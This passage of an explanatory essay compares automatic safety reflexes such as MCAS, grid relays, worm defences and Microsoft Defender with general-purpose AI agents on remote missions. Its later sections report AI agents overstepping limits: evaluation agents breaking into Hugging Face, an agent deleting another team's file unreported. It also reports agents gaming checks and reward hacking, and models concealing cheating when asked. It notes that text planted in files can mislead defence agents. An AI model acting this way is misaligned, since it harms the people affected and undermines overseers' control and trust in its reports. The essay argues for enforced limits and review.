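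### MCAS and the sensor it trusted

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was another simple reflex, but it contributed to two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner that killed 346 people. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up further when it was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

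After that crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded crews that they could stop the tail's electric motor with two switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so in March 2019, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail enough with the hand wheel. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

| | Auto-GCAS | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|
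| Trigger | The escape path is about to touch the terrain margin | One sensor reports too steep an angle |
| Action | Roll upright and pull up | Push the nose down |
| Duration | Seconds, until the jet is clear | Up to about 10 seconds, then again for as long as the reading stays high |
| How the pilot stops it | An override | Switches that also disable electric control of the tail |

The ECSS rule for spacecraft that forbids a fault response based on a single reading would have ruled out this design. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and always weakly enough for the pilots to counter it with the control column.

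### What makes a reflex acceptable

Auto-GCAS takes one action in response to a clear trigger, then returns control to the pilot after a few seconds. These limits let engineers test nearly everything it can do and let pilots learn what to expect. MCAS also had one action and a clear trigger, but it had no reliable way to check whether the trigger was real, and it repeatedly took control back from the pilots.

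A grid relay meets all four conditions. It opens one breaker when a measurement crosses a limit, and operators can close it again afterwards. Yet relays spread both blackouts, because the devices they protect share a grid. A relay that disconnects a line or power plant changes the readings at neighbouring relays, whereas Auto-GCAS does not push one F-16 towards the ground when it pulls up another. Engineers therefore also have to test what happens when many relays act within the same few seconds.

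### Reasoning before the emergency

General reasoning would be too slow for the relay. A language model that produces 250 words or parts of words a second would produce about four in the 17 milliseconds a relay needs. Auto-GCAS has slightly longer, but the jet in the example would lose 125 metres of height for each extra second of reasoning, and the program only has to work out whether the jet can still clear the ground. A general-purpose model might have detected that the sensor on Flight 610 was wrong, but a comparison with the second sensor would have done so too.

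Broader reasoning is more useful in the slower work around automatic protection. FirstEnergy's computers were failing for well over an hour before the Sammis-Star line tripped. In Spain, operators spent part of the last half hour before the blackout damping swings in the grid's power flows. They succeeded, but their measures raised the voltage. In both cases, an assistant that watched the whole grid might have pointed out the growing danger.

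A narrow program may be enough for much of this too. Albustami and Taha built one that estimates which relays would trip after a given event and looks for a fast way to prevent those trips. In simulations that included a grid of 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time the relays took to act. It still needs each relay's settings, and investigators had trouble collecting such data even after the blackout. A general-purpose model could help by reading documents from thousands of plants and listing settings that look wrong or are missing. Engineers would have weeks to check the list before changing a relay, so the model would not need authority to act alone.

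## Defending networks at machine speed

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading across the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It had done most of its damage before anyone could work out what was happening.

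At first, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same researchers' *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). At that pace, the time needed to go from one infected machine to *N* is

**8.5 seconds × log₂ *N***

Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. Reaching that number takes about 16 doublings, or 140 seconds.

The real spread took longer, partly because Slammer chose its targets at random, so more of its copies went to already infected machines as it spread. This alone would have made little difference, since the standard formula for growth in a limited population still gives 90% infection after about 165 seconds. A shortage of network capacity slowed the worm more. Early on, each infected machine sent about 4,000 copies a second, so 75,000 machines could have sent 300 million a second. But the copies filled the available links, and after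 about three minutes the total levelled off at around 55 million a second. At that rate, the worm tried each of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses about once every 78 seconds on average, so it took minutes to find the machines it had missed.

The Slammer worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of service. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which is quick for people. This reduced the traffic but protected hardly any machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

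People could have stopped it earlier. A researcher had found the flaw the previous July, and Microsoft had released a software patch before the flaw became public, so owners had months to install it.

### Four automatic responses

During an attack, a defence program can filter traffic by rule, isolate a machine, revoke access or patch the flaw being exploited. These responses differ in how easily people can undo them and in how much harm a false alarm causes.

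| Response | What it does | How people undo it | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by rule | Blocks traffic or files that match a description | Delete the rule | Everyone with a legitimate use for the blocked traffic loses it |
| Isolate a machine | Cuts it off from the network | Reconnect it | One person cannot work, or a whole service stops if the machine is a server |
| Revoke access | Disables an account | Enable it again | The people and programs that use the account cannot work |
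| Patch | Changes the faulty program | Reinstall the old version, if the machine still starts | The program may break for all its users, perhaps without anyone noticing at first |

Slammer was an ideal target for filtering because its traffic was easy to recognise and it used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues note that if it had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

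Undoing a response also does not undo its effects. Staff can reconnect a hospital computer in a minute, but a nurse may have needed it during the previous ten. A program should therefore act without waiting for a person only if the probability of a real attack is greater than

***F* / (*F* + *D*)**

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *D* is the damage a real attacker would do while the program waited. Suppose ten minutes of waiting would cost 50,000 dollars in a real attack. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs 100 dollars in lost work, the program should act whenever the probability is above 0.2%. If wrongly isolating an airline's check-in server costs 10 million dollars, the threshold is 99.5%. The same evidence can justify isolating the laptop and not the server.

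### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Patching takes the most understanding, because the defender has to find the flaw and correct it without breaking anything else. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tested whether machines could do this without human help. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

Each team's machine received programs that nobody outside the contest had seen. It had to find their flaws, prove them by attacking its rivals' copies, and repair its own. DARPA also scored the machines on keeping the software working, so a machine could not win by switching everything off. The contest ran on a network with no outside connection. Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), a finalist team's account, explains that no human took part during play.

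The final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge lasted almost ten hours, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The machines wrote 421 replacement programs over 96 rounds, according to *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* (Kerner, 2016). They proved flaws in 20 of 82 sets of programs, including at least five sets where they found flaws the organisers had not intended, according to Chris Eagle's figures, quoted in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017).

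Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the result a clear proof of principle for defence at machine speed. It was only a proof of principle, because the machines proved no flaws in three-quarters of the program sets and the software was much simpler than what companies use. The winner, Mayhem, played against human teams at a hacking contest the same week and came last, although it was ahead of some of them at times.

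### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software and gave the teams access to large language models. Organisers planted 63 flaws in programs that included web, medical and document software. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, which ran for about 143 hours. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each finalist could spend up to 85,000 dollars on computing and 50,000 dollars on language models.

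| | Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Written for the contest | Real, with planted flaws |
| Time without human help | Almost 10 hours | About 143 hours |
| Flaws found | In 20 of 82 program sets | 54 of 63 planted flaws |
| Repairs | 421 replacement programs | 43 of 63 planted flaws patched |
| Flaws nobody had planted | In at least 5 program sets | 18, with 11 patches |
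| Cost | About $55 million for the whole programme | About $152 per successful task |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the 2025 results. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws that had not been planted and 12 patches for them.

The 152-dollar figure is the cost per successful task, which could be patching a flaw, proving one, judging a bug report correctly or linking related findings. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent 359,000 dollars in total, including 82,000 on language models. The total comes to about 8,300 dollars for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, a figure that is high partly because seven teams were working on the same software. A single defender's cost per patch is probably between 152 and 8,300 dollars.

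As with Remote Agent, ordinary software faults had a large effect on the result. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through, and their teams were not allowed to restart them. Team Atlanta's system kept running and won by 393 points to 219. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

Some patches were also wrong in ways that automatic checks missed. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents proof of each planted flaw and asked them to fix it. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches that had passed every automatic check, and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped a program from crashing but left the underlying fault in place. One made an image program draw the wrong colours at the edges of a picture. Running the language models for this experiment cost about 340 dollars,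 while the human review took two person-weeks.

People built the systems, rehearsed with them in three unscored rounds and planted the flaws. The rules then barred people from intervening for 143 hours, although the speed of the work did not require this. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and a programmer who spent another hour reviewing it would often have caught the kind of error that the automatic checks missed.

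### A faulty update from CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike sends out new detection rules over the internet, so Falcon can recognise new kinds of attack without a new version of the program. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed millions of Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that could refer to 21 inputs when Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because all the earlier rules, and the tests, accepted any value for the 21st input. When a new rule required a particular value, Falcon tried to read the missing input and Windows crashed. A separate program had checked and approved the update because it expected 21 inputs.

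The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage* gives Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but more than 100 times the number of computers Slammer is known to have infected. The affected machines included some at hospitals and airlines.

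CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the update, but that did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. Staff often had to repair them one by one. Ten days after the update, the number of machines online was about 99% of normal. A fallback state, such as a return to Falcon's previous rules after a crash, might have prevented much of this work.

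CrowdStrike had also sent the rules to all these customers at once. If it had started with 1% of the machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 and could have stopped there. It now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to accept them. But this means most customers wait longer for protection, and even an hour would be far too long against a worm like Slammer. A company could keep a faster route for emergencies, but a mistake sent by that route would again reach everyone.

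The faulty rules were separate from Falcon's AI models, which shows that a defence can cause a disaster without being intelligent or unpredictable. Falcon was allowed to run in the most sensitive part of Windows on millions of machines, and they all received the same faulty rules.

### Less time to respond

AI has since given human defenders less time to respond. Microsoft's annual security report of October 2026 found that attackers who have broken into a network now use AI to complete some of their next steps, such as moving to other machines and copying data, in minutes instead of days. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) adds that the most sophisticated groups need little human involvement in these campaigns. The share of break-ins that began with a flaw in a public-facing program, such as a website, rose from 15% in 2025 to 24% in 2026, probably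 in part because AI helps attackers find such flaws.

Defenders also have less time before a break-in. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports from the same study that the median time from discovering a flaw to having a working attack is now under a day. A company that installs patches once a week will often be too late.

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described an attack it called JadePuffer. Sysdig considers it the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and carried out from start to finish (Constantin, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, 2026). Ransomware locks up a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. When one step failed, the agent corrected its mistake in 31 seconds (MATR, *JADEPUFFER*, 2026), possibly less time than a person on duty would need to read the alert.

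Microsoft and Sysdig both sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about fast attacks. But Microsoft concluded that none of these methods is new. When its staff attacked AI systems to test them, they mostly exploited an old weakness, "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". Companies can correct that in advance and at human speed. An intruder who steals an account with access to only one folder gains much less by working quickly.

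### What Microsoft Defender does without approval

Microsoft's security software, Defender, can already respond to an attack in progress without asking anyone. Microsoft lists the main actions it can take:

- tell other computers to refuse all contact with a suspicious machine
- cut a compromised machine off from the network
- disable a user's account
- stop a suspicious user from reaching protected machines, while leaving the account itself active

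Defender combines signals from email, accounts and devices before it acts. It uses several purpose-built AI models, including small language models. The models may be complex, but they choose from a short list of actions, so Defender's automatic response is a narrow system.

Microsoft also limits where Defender can use its strongest actions. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* explains that the automatic isolation introduced in May 2026 works only on ordinary users' computers. On critical servers, Defender instead blocks particular kinds of traffic and leaves essential functions running. Customers can exempt chosen users and devices altogether, although Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. trackr.live recommends that business managers help choose the exemptions, because security staff may not know which machines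 a company cannot do without.

Microsoft says it is at least 99% confident in these actions. This figure describes how often Defender is right when it acts, so up to ten of every 1,000 actions may affect a harmless user or machine. It does not measure how many attacks Defender misses, and the error rate at a particular company could be higher. According to trackr.live, Microsoft has not published overall false-alarm rates from customers.

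Staff can reverse every automatic action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how they re-enable an account or release a device after an investigation. But releasing a device can fail if isolation also cuts the link staff need to reach it. trackr.live warns that some remote workers' computers send all their traffic through a company network and may lose contact with Defender once isolated.

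The speed Defender adds varies between attacks. Microsoft (2025) lists a ransomware attack stopped in under two minutes, which would leave a person very little time to investigate. Trackr.live recounts two older cases, in which Defender blocked one attack about 30 minutes after it began and another at 4 a.m. A person on duty might have stopped either one. In those cases, automation made up for a shortage of staff at least as much as for slow human reactions.

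### An opponent that adapts

Network defence is perhaps the strongest case for a general-purpose agent of all these settings, because the opponent adapts. Unlike lightning, which does not respond to a relay's settings, an attacker can study a filter and change the parts of the attack it detects. If the attacker has an AI agent that can try another approach in 31 seconds, a defender with a fixed list of rules may always be behind.

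The AI Cyber Challenge supports part of this argument. The teams' systems found 22 planted flaws missed by a standard testing method that feeds a program many varied inputs. Zhang and colleagues mostly credit language models, which could work out what kind of input a program expected. In their patching experiment, a general-purpose coding agent correctly fixed 33 of the 63 flaws, and an agent specialised in security fixed 31. Both used the same language model, so for this task a broad model seems to have mattered more than a specialised design.

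However, those agents were finding and repairing flaws, which is a different task from deciding how to act on a live network. A defender often does not need to understand a new attack to contain it. If a receptionist's computer starts contacting thousands of others, isolating it works whether the cause is an old worm or a new method. The attacker can avoid this response by moving more slowly, but that gives people more time to respond.

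An adaptive opponent can also turn the defence program against its owner. An attacker might imitate the signs of a break-in on healthy machines so that the program isolates them, much as an enemy can jam a drone to trigger its lost-link procedure. A general-purpose agent also has to read emails, files and logs that the attacker may have written, and these could contain text meant to mislead it. Giving the defence program more authority also increases what an attacker gains by taking it over. Coker reports Microsoft's warning that an attacker who takes over an AI agent inherits its access to other systems.

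An agent can also exceed its authority without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

A company can get much of the benefit of a general-purpose agent without giving it control of the network. The agent could investigate alerts, propose new filters and draft patches, and a narrow program could carry out a few permitted actions. Microsoft (2026) expects attackers and defenders to operate increasingly at machine speed. The narrow program can already work that fast, and the agent's slower work leaves time for review.

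### Reviewing an action ten minutes later

Unlike the operators of a distant spacecraft, network defenders usually have a working link to most of their machines and can often reverse a decision before it does much harm. They react too slowly to stop the first few seconds of an attack, but they can still supervise the response after that.

A company could, for example, let its defence program isolate any office laptop immediately, but no more than 50 an hour without approval. It could require a person's approval before the program acted on a server, and have every isolation end after an hour unless someone extended it. If the program isolated 1,000 laptops in a year and was wrong about 1% of them, ten people would be disconnected by mistake. If staff reviewed each case within ten minutes, those ten people would lose less than two hours of work in total.

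The hourly limit would also contain a fault like CrowdStrike's, or an attacker setting off false alarms. But it would be a poor defence against a worm like Slammer, which could infect the next 50 machines in seconds. To stop such a worm, the company could prepare a filter that blocks one little-used kind of traffic everywhere. The filter would affect far more machines than isolating 50 laptops, but staff could remove it in moments, and they would already have decided that the network could manage without that traffic for a while.

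Patches need a stricter rule, because a wrong one can do damage that nobody notices for weeks. Even when attackers can use a new flaw in less than a day, a person usually has time to read the patch and try it on a few machines. If an attack has already started, the program can isolate the vulnerable machines while the person reviews the patch.

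## Whether these settings justify general-purpose agents

Network defenders can review what their software did ten minutes earlier. A lander on Europa that has just lost contact with Earth for 42 hours has nobody to review its decisions, so it is a better test of whether isolation justifies a general-purpose agent. The argument that it does runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot supervise some valuable tasks live.
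2. Those tasks bring surprises that nobody listed in advance.
3. Only a general-purpose agent can deal with such surprises.
4. Engineers should therefore build such agents and put them in control.

### Testing the steps

Perseverance's landing was a valuable task that people could not supervise. But once the rover was on the ground, it could stop and wait for its drivers.

Nobody had listed the possibility that Schiaparelli's sensor would stay saturated, but measuring the sensor before launch would have exposed the problem. The argument for general-purpose agents depends on surprises that nobody could have foreseen at a reasonable cost, and those are less common.

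A simple rule can handle an unforeseen cause when the remedy is always the same, so general-purpose agents are not the only systems that can deal with surprises. Voyager 2's routine antenna realignment, for example, would probably have corrected the controllers' 2023 pointing error, although nobody had designed it for that. A more plausible argument for a general-purpose agent is that it would deal with some surprises that no practical set of rules covers.

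A general-purpose agent's ability to handle surprises would not by itself justify putting it in control, because it would also make mistakes. Suppose a Europa lander has a 5% chance of meeting a surprise that would defeat fixed rules, and an agent would save the mission in half of those cases. The agent then adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success. But if it also runs routine operations and makes 3,000 decisions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal mistake, it lowers that chance by about 3 points, so the mission would be slightly safer without it. The agent would be much more useful if it took over only when the ordinary software had run out of options.

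### What opponents mean by full autonomy

Two position papers oppose fully autonomous AI but define it differently. Mitchell and colleagues define it by whether a system writes and runs its own code. They place such systems at the top of a five-level scale of how much an AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second-highest level, people decide which functions exist, and the system chooses which to use, when and how.

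Mitchell and colleagues weigh autonomy against 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, and conclude that the risks to people grow as people give up control. They see a particular danger at the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own code and can create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer systems that keep some human control.

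*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale from earlier work on intelligent control. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people have set, one at the second can adapt to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it reaches the third level without responsible human oversight.

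Perseverance is not fully autonomous by either definition. It adapts its timetable, but people wrote its code, set its objectives and review what it does. A general-purpose model that only chose among actions people had programmed would not be fully autonomous by either definition either.

| Design | Writes and runs its own code | Sets its own objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Perseverance | No | No |
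| General-purpose model choosing from a fixed list of actions | No | No |
| General-purpose agent that can reprogram its spacecraft | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Interstellar probe that rewrites itself, including its reward | Yes | Yes |

Neither paper's list of opposing views includes the objection that people sometimes cannot reach the machine. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the habit of treating all AI agents alike, and the view that full autonomy could help people understand intelligence, offset human error or solve global problems. Of the six objections that Adewumi and colleagues answer, the closest is that human involvement slows progress. They reply that without this involvement, people would make no meaningful contribution. That reply has little force for a flight over Titan, because nobody on Earth could steer the aircraft anyway.

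Mitchell and colleagues set one condition that affects distant machines, which is that people need access to an agent's environment so they can say "no" when it departs from human values and goals. As support, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

A strict reading of the condition would rule out a general-purpose agent on Titan, because a human's refusal could arrive three hours after the action. It would hardly affect Voyager's thruster rule, which leaves people little to refuse. The condition therefore matters more as a machine's range of actions grows. Adewumi and colleagues are more flexible. They let developers decide what responsible oversight means for each use, so a review at the next contact window might qualify.

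### What generality would add

The best reason to want a general-purpose agent is still that it could handle faults nobody foresaw. On a Europa lander, an agent that quickly fixed such a fault at the start of a blackout could save more than a day and a half of a 20-day mission. General-purpose agents could also recognise a strange event before it faded, or respond to an attacker who keeps changing methods.

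Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, argues that satellite constellations are becoming harder for people to run as they grow, and that AI will soon be able to help. This need not contradict Tremper, who judged AI unready for the much harder job of keeping human travellers safe on a voyage.

Halliwell's argument is about cost. If one operator could look after 50 satellites, a constellation of 10,000 would need 200 operators on duty at all times, or about 1,000 staff to cover every shift. Human supervision would be expensive but possible, because a radio signal reaches a satellite in low Earth orbit in a fraction of a second.

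Bad habits can also spread through a fleet of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Catching a cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so themselves, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

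Vaid's agents, which were not flying satellites, had a channel for passing on mistakes. Robots that share their findings, as CSIRO Data61's did underground, would have a similar one if general-purpose models controlled them.

### A general model with narrow authority

A middle position keeps the broad reasoning but restricts what it can do. On a lander, it might work like this:

1. The ordinary flight software runs the craft until it meets a fault it cannot resolve.
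2. A general-purpose model reads the sensor data and proposes an explanation and an action.
3. A separate, simpler program checks that the action is on a fixed list and stays within limits on power, temperature and movement.
4. If the action passes, the craft carries it out. Otherwise the craft stays in its fallback state.
5. A recorder that the model cannot alter stores the data, the proposal and the result for people to review.

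Parts of this already exist. JPL's engineers checked Claude's waypoints before Perseverance followed them. For the Astrobee robot, a learned model suggests routes and a conventional program enforces the safety constraints on them.

The limits have to be enforced outside the model, because a model told never to let the battery fall below 40% may not comply. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while mentioning them in their reasoning. A switch that disconnects the drill when the battery reaches 40% works whether or not the model follows instructions.

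There is some evidence that such barriers work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function used in grading. According to the paper's summary, simple changes to the test environment cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, without making the models less successful. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

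### When nobody is watching

A limit enforced by a switch works whether or not anyone is watching, but without live supervision, people cannot step in when an agent does harm that its limits do not cover.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An agent told to free up memory on a lander could similarly delete pictures that had not yet reached Earth, and every deletion would be permitted.

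Engineers could prevent this with another limit, such as requiring the craft to keep each picture until Earth confirms it has arrived. But they would be listing dangers in advance again, which the general-purpose model was supposed to make unnecessary. The list should at least be shorter, because it covers only the harms the craft must never cause, rather than every fault it might meet.

Later review can catch some of the remaining problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* found that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every incident it lists. Monitoring a distant lander this way requires sending a complete record to Earth, and the link may be too slow to do that before the agent makes its next important decision.

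People should not rely on the agent's own summary. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. If the link can carry little data, the raw commands and a few key sensor readings may be more useful than a fluent explanation.

OpenAI found related problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). It would also go beyond its task without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

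On Earth, developers can train a model to ask when it is unsure. An agent on Titan could ask too, but in flight it would have to act before an answer came. When in doubt, it would need to choose the more limited action, such as returning to a known landing site.

### Cheating over a long mission

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate is 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Faisal gives the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

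If an agent cheats on a share *p* of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in *n* tasks is

**1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>**

An agent that handled one open-ended task a day would handle 20 on the Europa mission and about 1,200 over the 3.3 years planned for Dragonfly on Titan.

| Model | Cheating rate in tests | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks | Expected cheats in 1,200 tasks |
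|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 57% | 49 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% | 96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost 100% | 754 |

Most of these cheats might do little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and rates 3.4% as severe, meaning they involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides cheating. People are also more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance.

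As a rough illustration, if 3.4% of cheats were severe, an agent with the lowest rate in the table would have a 28% chance of at least one severe incident in 1,200 tasks. To reduce that chance to 1%, the agent could cheat on only about 1 task in 4,000, about 30 times less often than GPT-6.2 Astra did in the tests. By the 3/*n* formula for clean records, engineers would need about 12,000 independent test tasks with no cheating to support a claim that the rate is that low.

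### Why laboratory rates may not transfer

A real mission could go better than the table suggests. A test of cheating has to include opportunities to cheat, but an agent running a lander with a jammed drill may have no automatic grader to fool. Engineers could also remove many shortcuts before launch, as in Thaman's experiment.

There are also reasons to expect a model to behave worse in use than in tests. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Its summary suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. A lander would use its general-purpose model mainly when the ordinary software had failed to find a solution, so the model's tasks would tend to be hard. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in use.

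Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that even trivial cheating is a sign of trouble where more is at stake. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This suggests that a model's cheating rate can be evidence about its wider behaviour, but it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave on a mission.

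The measurements are uncertain too. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate, which would put its chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks between 21% and 80%. UK AISI treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

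Tasks on a real mission would not be independent either. An agent might cheat only on one kind of problem, but do so every time. A mission would go well if that problem never came up, but if it came up daily, the same failure could recur every day until someone on Earth noticed.

### From Titan to Earth

Even if engineers showed that a general-purpose agent should control a craft on Titan, using the same agent in most offices, hospitals and power stations would need a separate justification. The argument for Titan would depend on nobody being able to respond in time, and on the main loss being a spacecraft and its science. In those other settings, someone can respond, and a mistake could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

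A general-purpose agent could still spread beyond these settings because it is useful in many places. Nobody could use Perseverance's planner to run a hospital, but a developer could copy a general-purpose model from Titan to a hospital in minutes and point to its success in space. That success would be weak evidence that the model would be safe in the hospital. After 1,200 tasks without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.25% per task, and it would apply only to the kind of work the agent had done on Titan.

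It makes more sense to gather evidence about an agent on Earth first, where people can watch it, stop it and often repair any damage. They can let it do thousands of tasks before sending it somewhere they cannot intervene. AstroForge similarly plans to run Solo in shadow mode before giving it control.

Fixed limits would help contain the spread. If a craft's authority comes from its own list of permitted actions, copying the model does not copy that authority. Someone who wanted the model to run a water-treatment plant would have to write a new list, and others could ask which of the listed actions a person could supervise.

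Weapons are a harder case because a drone whose communications are jammed can be as unreachable as a craft on Titan while flying over a town. Adewumi and colleagues consider autonomous weapons without responsible human oversight an existential threat, even if the weapons only adapt to their surroundings and do not set their own objectives.

A rule that gave agents more authority whenever nobody could reach them would give companies a reason to make agents hard to reach, for example by cutting the night shift. Adewumi and colleagues argue for human oversight even where full automation would be possible and profitable, partly because oversight gives workers time to learn new skills.
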